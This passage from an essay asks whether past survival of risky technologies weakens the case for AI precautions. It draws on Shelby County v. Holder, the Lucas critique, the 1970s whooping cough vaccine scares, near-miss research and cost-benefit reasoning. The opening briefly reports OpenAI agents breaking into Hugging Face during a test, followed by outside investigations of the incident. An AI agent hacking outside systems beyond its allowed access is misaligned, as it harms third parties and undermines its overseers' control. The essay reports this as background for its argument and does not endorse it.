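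How much people learn also depends on what they are allowed to examine. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the break-in, but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The 27 June decision to let the test continue fell outside those dates, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of why its staff made it. Amodei wants the law to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", which would let them examine such decisions as they happen.

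## Whether past survival can be used against precaution

Outside evaluators and delayed training runs cost money, and someone impressed by humanity's record may doubt that they are worth it. Written out, the reasoning has three steps:

1. No technology has destroyed humanity.
2. AI therefore probably won't destroy humanity either.
3. Precautions against AI are therefore unnecessary.

Few writers state the argument this bluntly. Mueller argues for something close to the second step, and readers can easily move on to the third after seeing his long list of failed prophecies.

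The obvious objection is that people may have survived past technologies because they thought precautions were necessary. They locked up their bombs and phased out CFCs.

A person can consistently believe that people contained the hydrogen bomb and that AI will be harmless whatever anybody does, but it is a mistake to infer the second from the first. The claim that AI probably won't destroy humanity may assume that people take as much care as before. The record gives that claim some support, but it is no reason to take less care. The claim may instead be that AI probably won't destroy humanity even if nobody takes any care. That would make precautions unnecessary, but people can't establish it from a record of surviving while they took care. In the containment world of the invented example, the risk was 2% with as much care as before and 40% with none.

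The argument would also have failed in the past. In 1974 nobody had ever seen an industrial chemical damage the ozone layer. A CFC manufacturer could have cited that record against Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, and would have been wrong.

### Umbrellas and inflation

Lawyers and economists have faced the same problem. Under Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, American states and counties with a record of keeping black citizens from voting needed federal approval before changing their voting laws. The rule seems to have worked. In Mississippi, the share of black adults registered to vote rose from 6.7% in 1965 to 76.1% in 2004. The Attorney General objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade, but to 0.16% in the last decade before Congress renewed the Act in 2006.

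In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that decided which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that dropping the approval rule while it was working was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also described a trap for the law's defenders. If the law works, there is less discrimination to cite and opponents call it unnecessary, but if it doesn't, there is plenty to cite and little reason to renew it.

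The majority agreed that the Act had caused much of the improvement. But they objected, in the opinion FindLaw reprints, that Ginsburg's side could credit deterrence however clean the record became, which would make Section 5 "effectively immune from scrutiny". This is the same as the elephant-repellent objection, and the umbrella comparison doesn't answer it because it assumes that the danger is still present.

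Ginsburg had evidence that the danger remained. The approval rule had stopped hundreds of discriminatory changes since Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act in 1982. In 2008 the city of Calera, in Shelby County itself, asked to redraw its districts in a way that would eliminate the only one with a black majority. The Justice Department objected, but the city held the election anyway, and the district's black councilman lost his seat. He regained it after the department forced the city to restore the district. Officials actually proposed these changes, so the proposals are evidence of what some places would do without the rule.

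The majority's better argument was that Congress needed current reasons for treating some states differently from others. The formula that decided where the rule applied relied on voting tests and turnout from the 1960s and early 1970s. The majority also left in place a nationwide ban on racial discrimination in voting. But within hours of the decision, Texas said it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to approve the year before. In 2016 an appeals court found that the law had a discriminatory effect.

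The economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of the point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had noticed that unemployment was usually lower when prices rose faster. Some inferred that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's model, a producer who sees the price of his goods rise can't tell whether customers want more of them or all prices are going up. He produces a little more in case demand has risen. Output across the economy therefore exceeds its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

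extra output = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and producers expect 2% inflation. In a year when prices rise by 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist who studies many such years will find a reliable relationship between inflation and output. But if the government makes 4% inflation its permanent policy, producers come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears.

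Lucas concluded that a model can forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for predicting the effects of another. People base their decisions partly on the policy, so a new policy changes the relationships the model relies on. For the same reason, survival under a policy of precaution is a poor guide to what would happen without it.

Lucas's argument adds to Ginsburg's that removing a protection can change the danger itself. Companies may take bigger risks once nobody is checking them, whereas rain falls no harder on people without umbrellas. If they do, anyone who assumes that companies will keep behaving as they do now will underestimate the effect of dropping a rule. People can also become more careful without a protection, as when they drive more cautiously on a road without barriers. The critique applies equally to supporters of regulation, because a rule similar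 to one that worked on chemical manufacturers may not work on AI companies, which might find different ways around it.

### Whooping cough after the vaccine

Some people have acted on the belief that a danger had gone, and we know the results. One example involves whooping cough (pertussis), a bacterial infection that can kill babies. After the Second World War, many countries began vaccinating children against it, and reported cases fell by 90 to 99 percent.

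*Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) describes how people paid more attention to the vaccine's side effects as pertussis became rare. In Japan, which had few cases and no deaths by 1974, campaigners said that nobody needed the vaccine any more because "there was practically no more pertussis in the community". After two infants died within a day of vaccination, the health ministry stopped using the vaccine, and later allowed it only for children over two. The share of infants vaccinated fell from nearly 80% in 1974 to 10% in 1976. In 1979 an epidemic caused more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.

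In 1967 Justus Ström, an influential Swedish doctor, took a low-hazard view of whooping cough. He argued that economic, social and medical progress had made the disease milder, and he questioned whether children still needed the vaccine. Swedish paediatricians later lost confidence in the vaccine, partly because some vaccinated children still fell ill. Coverage fell from 90% in 1974 to 12% in 1979, when the Swedish medical society abandoned the vaccine to wait for a better one. In the early 1980s, about one in thirty Swedish children under five caught whooping cough each year.

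A 1974 report linking the whooping cough vaccine to 36 cases of neurological illness frightened British parents. Coverage fell from more than three quarters of young children to about a third, and doctors reported more than 100,000 cases of whooping cough between 1977 and 1979.

Countries that kept vaccinating had 10 to 100 times fewer reported whooping cough cases for their size, according to Gangarosa and colleagues. The best test of Ström's theory is the comparison between East and West Germany. East Germany vaccinated 95% of its children and had one or two cases per 100,000 people a year. West Germany vaccinated only about 11% and had an estimated 180. West Germany was richer, so economic progress can't explain why the East had so few cases.

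These figures are rough because countries count cases differently, and West German doctors did not have to report the disease. But in several countries, at different times, cases rose when vaccination fell and dropped again when it recovered, so it is hard to believe that the vaccine made no difference.

It is less clear how many parents refused the vaccine because they thought whooping cough had gone. Most of the publicity was about side effects. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* argues that the scare revived a suspicion of vaccines dating back to the nineteenth-century compulsory vaccination laws, and that forgetting the disease was not the main cause. Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* calls the parents' worry reasonable, because this vaccine had unusually harsh side effects in children.

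Refusing a vaccine could even make sense for a single family. When nearly all other children are immune, an unvaccinated child seldom meets the infection, so the vaccine's small risk can look larger than the risk from the disease. The disease returns only when many families refuse for this reason.

People could correct the mistake, which would be impossible after a disaster that left no survivors. Japan began using a vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981, and cases fell sharply. In Britain, a national review restored confidence in the old vaccine, and the government paid family doctors who vaccinated enough children.

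### When an escape feels like a success

Several experiments help explain how people come to trust a record that includes lucky escapes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a problem that only luck kept from destroying the mission. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

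A second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants took charge of an imaginary Mars rover and chose between a safer and a riskier course. Everyone saw the same data on how often such vehicles failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and they think the near misses lowered the risk people felt.

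It can be reasonable to feel somewhat reassured after escaping a disaster. Suppose we think a trip is equally likely to carry a 10% or a 40% risk of disaster, for an average of 25%. After one safe trip, our average estimate should fall to 22%. But we also learn from a near miss that something went wrong, which should often raise our estimate. The people in the rover experiment already had the failure data, so they had less to learn from an escape.

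People don't always react this way. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and were more careful if they saw it as one that almost happened. The study covered decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling. It defined near misses as escapes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters that someone prevents at the last minute, as Petrov may have done.

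Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed the state, but the researchers found no sign that this false alarm made residents less willing to leave when Fran approached. So a lucky escape can mislead people, but its effect depends heavily on how they understand it.

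### Where the objection has no force

The objection applies only to people who conclude from survival alone that precaution is unnecessary, even though precaution may be why we survived. Critics of precaution can often avoid that inference.

Some critics of precaution have evidence besides past survival that the hazard is low, as biologists did for most recombinant DNA experiments. Similar evidence led Congress to repeal the saccharin warning label in 2000, so supporters of the repeal did not need to rely on Americans having survived saccharin so far.

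In other cases the danger is real but the precaution does nothing about it. In the 1950s American schools taught children to hide under their desks during a nuclear attack. Nuclear war became no more likely when the schools gave up these drills. Anyone who wants to drop such a precaution needs evidence that it was useless, such as a comparison with places that never had it. If the ordinary-engineering version of the containment reading is right, many special measures against past technologies were useless in this sense.

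A critic may also want to keep every precaution that worked before and oppose only new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan take roughly this position in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that programs that find software flaws faster than people can have been freely downloadable for years, and that defenders now use them routinely. On their account, the record is good because defences improved while the tools stayed available, so a government that takes the same approach to AI is not giving up any precaution that worked.

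Kapoor and Narayanan also give examples of government overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly helping someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions on AI would spread to later technologies, until governments had lasting control over what people may build and publish.

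Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than hacking tools can still disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan, but they need evidence about AI, because the umbrella comparison doesn't justify adding to existing precautions.

### Precautions that do harm

The whooping cough scare can also support the opposite lesson, because the people who stopped vaccinating were taking a precaution. Japan's health ministry withdrew the vaccine after two deaths, before anyone had shown that the vaccine caused them. This was a clear example of precaution, defined as restricting an activity before its harm has been demonstrated. Whooping cough returned as a result, and children died of it.

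Avoiding one danger often means accepting another. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads as a result. Delaying AI could similarly lead to deaths if it postponed a medical discovery, or could leave hospitals without a tool for finding flaws in their software. These losses are as hard to see as the disasters that precautions prevent, since nobody can name the patients whom an earlier discovery would have saved.

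Supporters of precaution can also misuse the record, by arguing that people have always contained their dangers in time and so will contain AI. This has the same fault as the argument from survival. People contained earlier dangers because some of them did not assume that somebody else would. Suppose ten people could each prevent a disaster, and each has an independent 50% chance of acting. The chance that nobody acts is about one in a thousand. If confidence in the others lowers each person's chance of acting to 10%, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 35%. People also haven't always contained dangers in time, since governments allowed leaded petrol for decades after doctors had warned against it.

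People who warn that a technology is dangerous need evidence other than the absence of a disaster, because that outcome is at least as likely if the technology was never dangerous. Some people nonetheless treat every such outcome as proof that the warning was right.

### Weighing a particular precaution

Since survival can't settle whether precautions in general are worthwhile, we have to weigh each one separately. Let p be our credence that a precaution is needed, meaning the probability we give to the danger being real and to nothing else preventing it. Let B be the harm the precaution would then avert, C its cost, and R the harm we expect it to cause. The precaution is worth taking if

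pB > C + R

Suppose a safety rule for AI companies costs $2 billion a year. If the rule is needed, it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, an expected benefit of $10 billion a year. With no side effects, the rule is worth having if the chance that it is needed is above 20%, so someone who is 70% sure it isn't needed should still support it. But if the rule also delays useful products, at a further cost of $2 billion a year, that chance has to exceed 40%, and the same person should oppose it.

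The survival record matters only through its effect on p. Surviving with the precaution in place should hardly change p, but p should fall if people drop the precaution somewhere and no harm follows.

Gangarosa and colleagues report that between 0.1% and 4% of whooping cough patients suffer severe neurological damage, and that severe side effects of the vaccine are too rare to measure. At Sweden's whooping cough rate in the early 1980s, the disease would cause such damage in roughly 3 to 135 of every 100,000 children under five each year. The vaccine was therefore clearly worth having, although a parent in 1975 who had read only about the 36 British cases could not have known this.

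The rule is much harder to apply to extinction. If we count the loss of humanity's whole future, B becomes so large that even a tiny p seems to justify any precaution. But R can become just as large, because slowing AI down could also conceivably lead to extinction, for instance by delaying a defence against an engineered disease. Jonas's principle that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity doesn't help if both choices risk extinction. We can only compare the evidence for the two scenarios, and small invented probabilities are not evidence for either.

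Making a precaution temporary helps, because people can learn more before deciding whether to keep it. Congress first passed Section 5 for five years and had to renew it four times, but at each renewal it faced the trap Ginsburg described. The more useful evidence was the number of discriminatory changes that officials had proposed and Section 5 had stopped. For AI, the equivalent is a public count of the times a safeguard caught a model doing something dangerous, with enough detail for outsiders to judge what would have happened without the safeguard.
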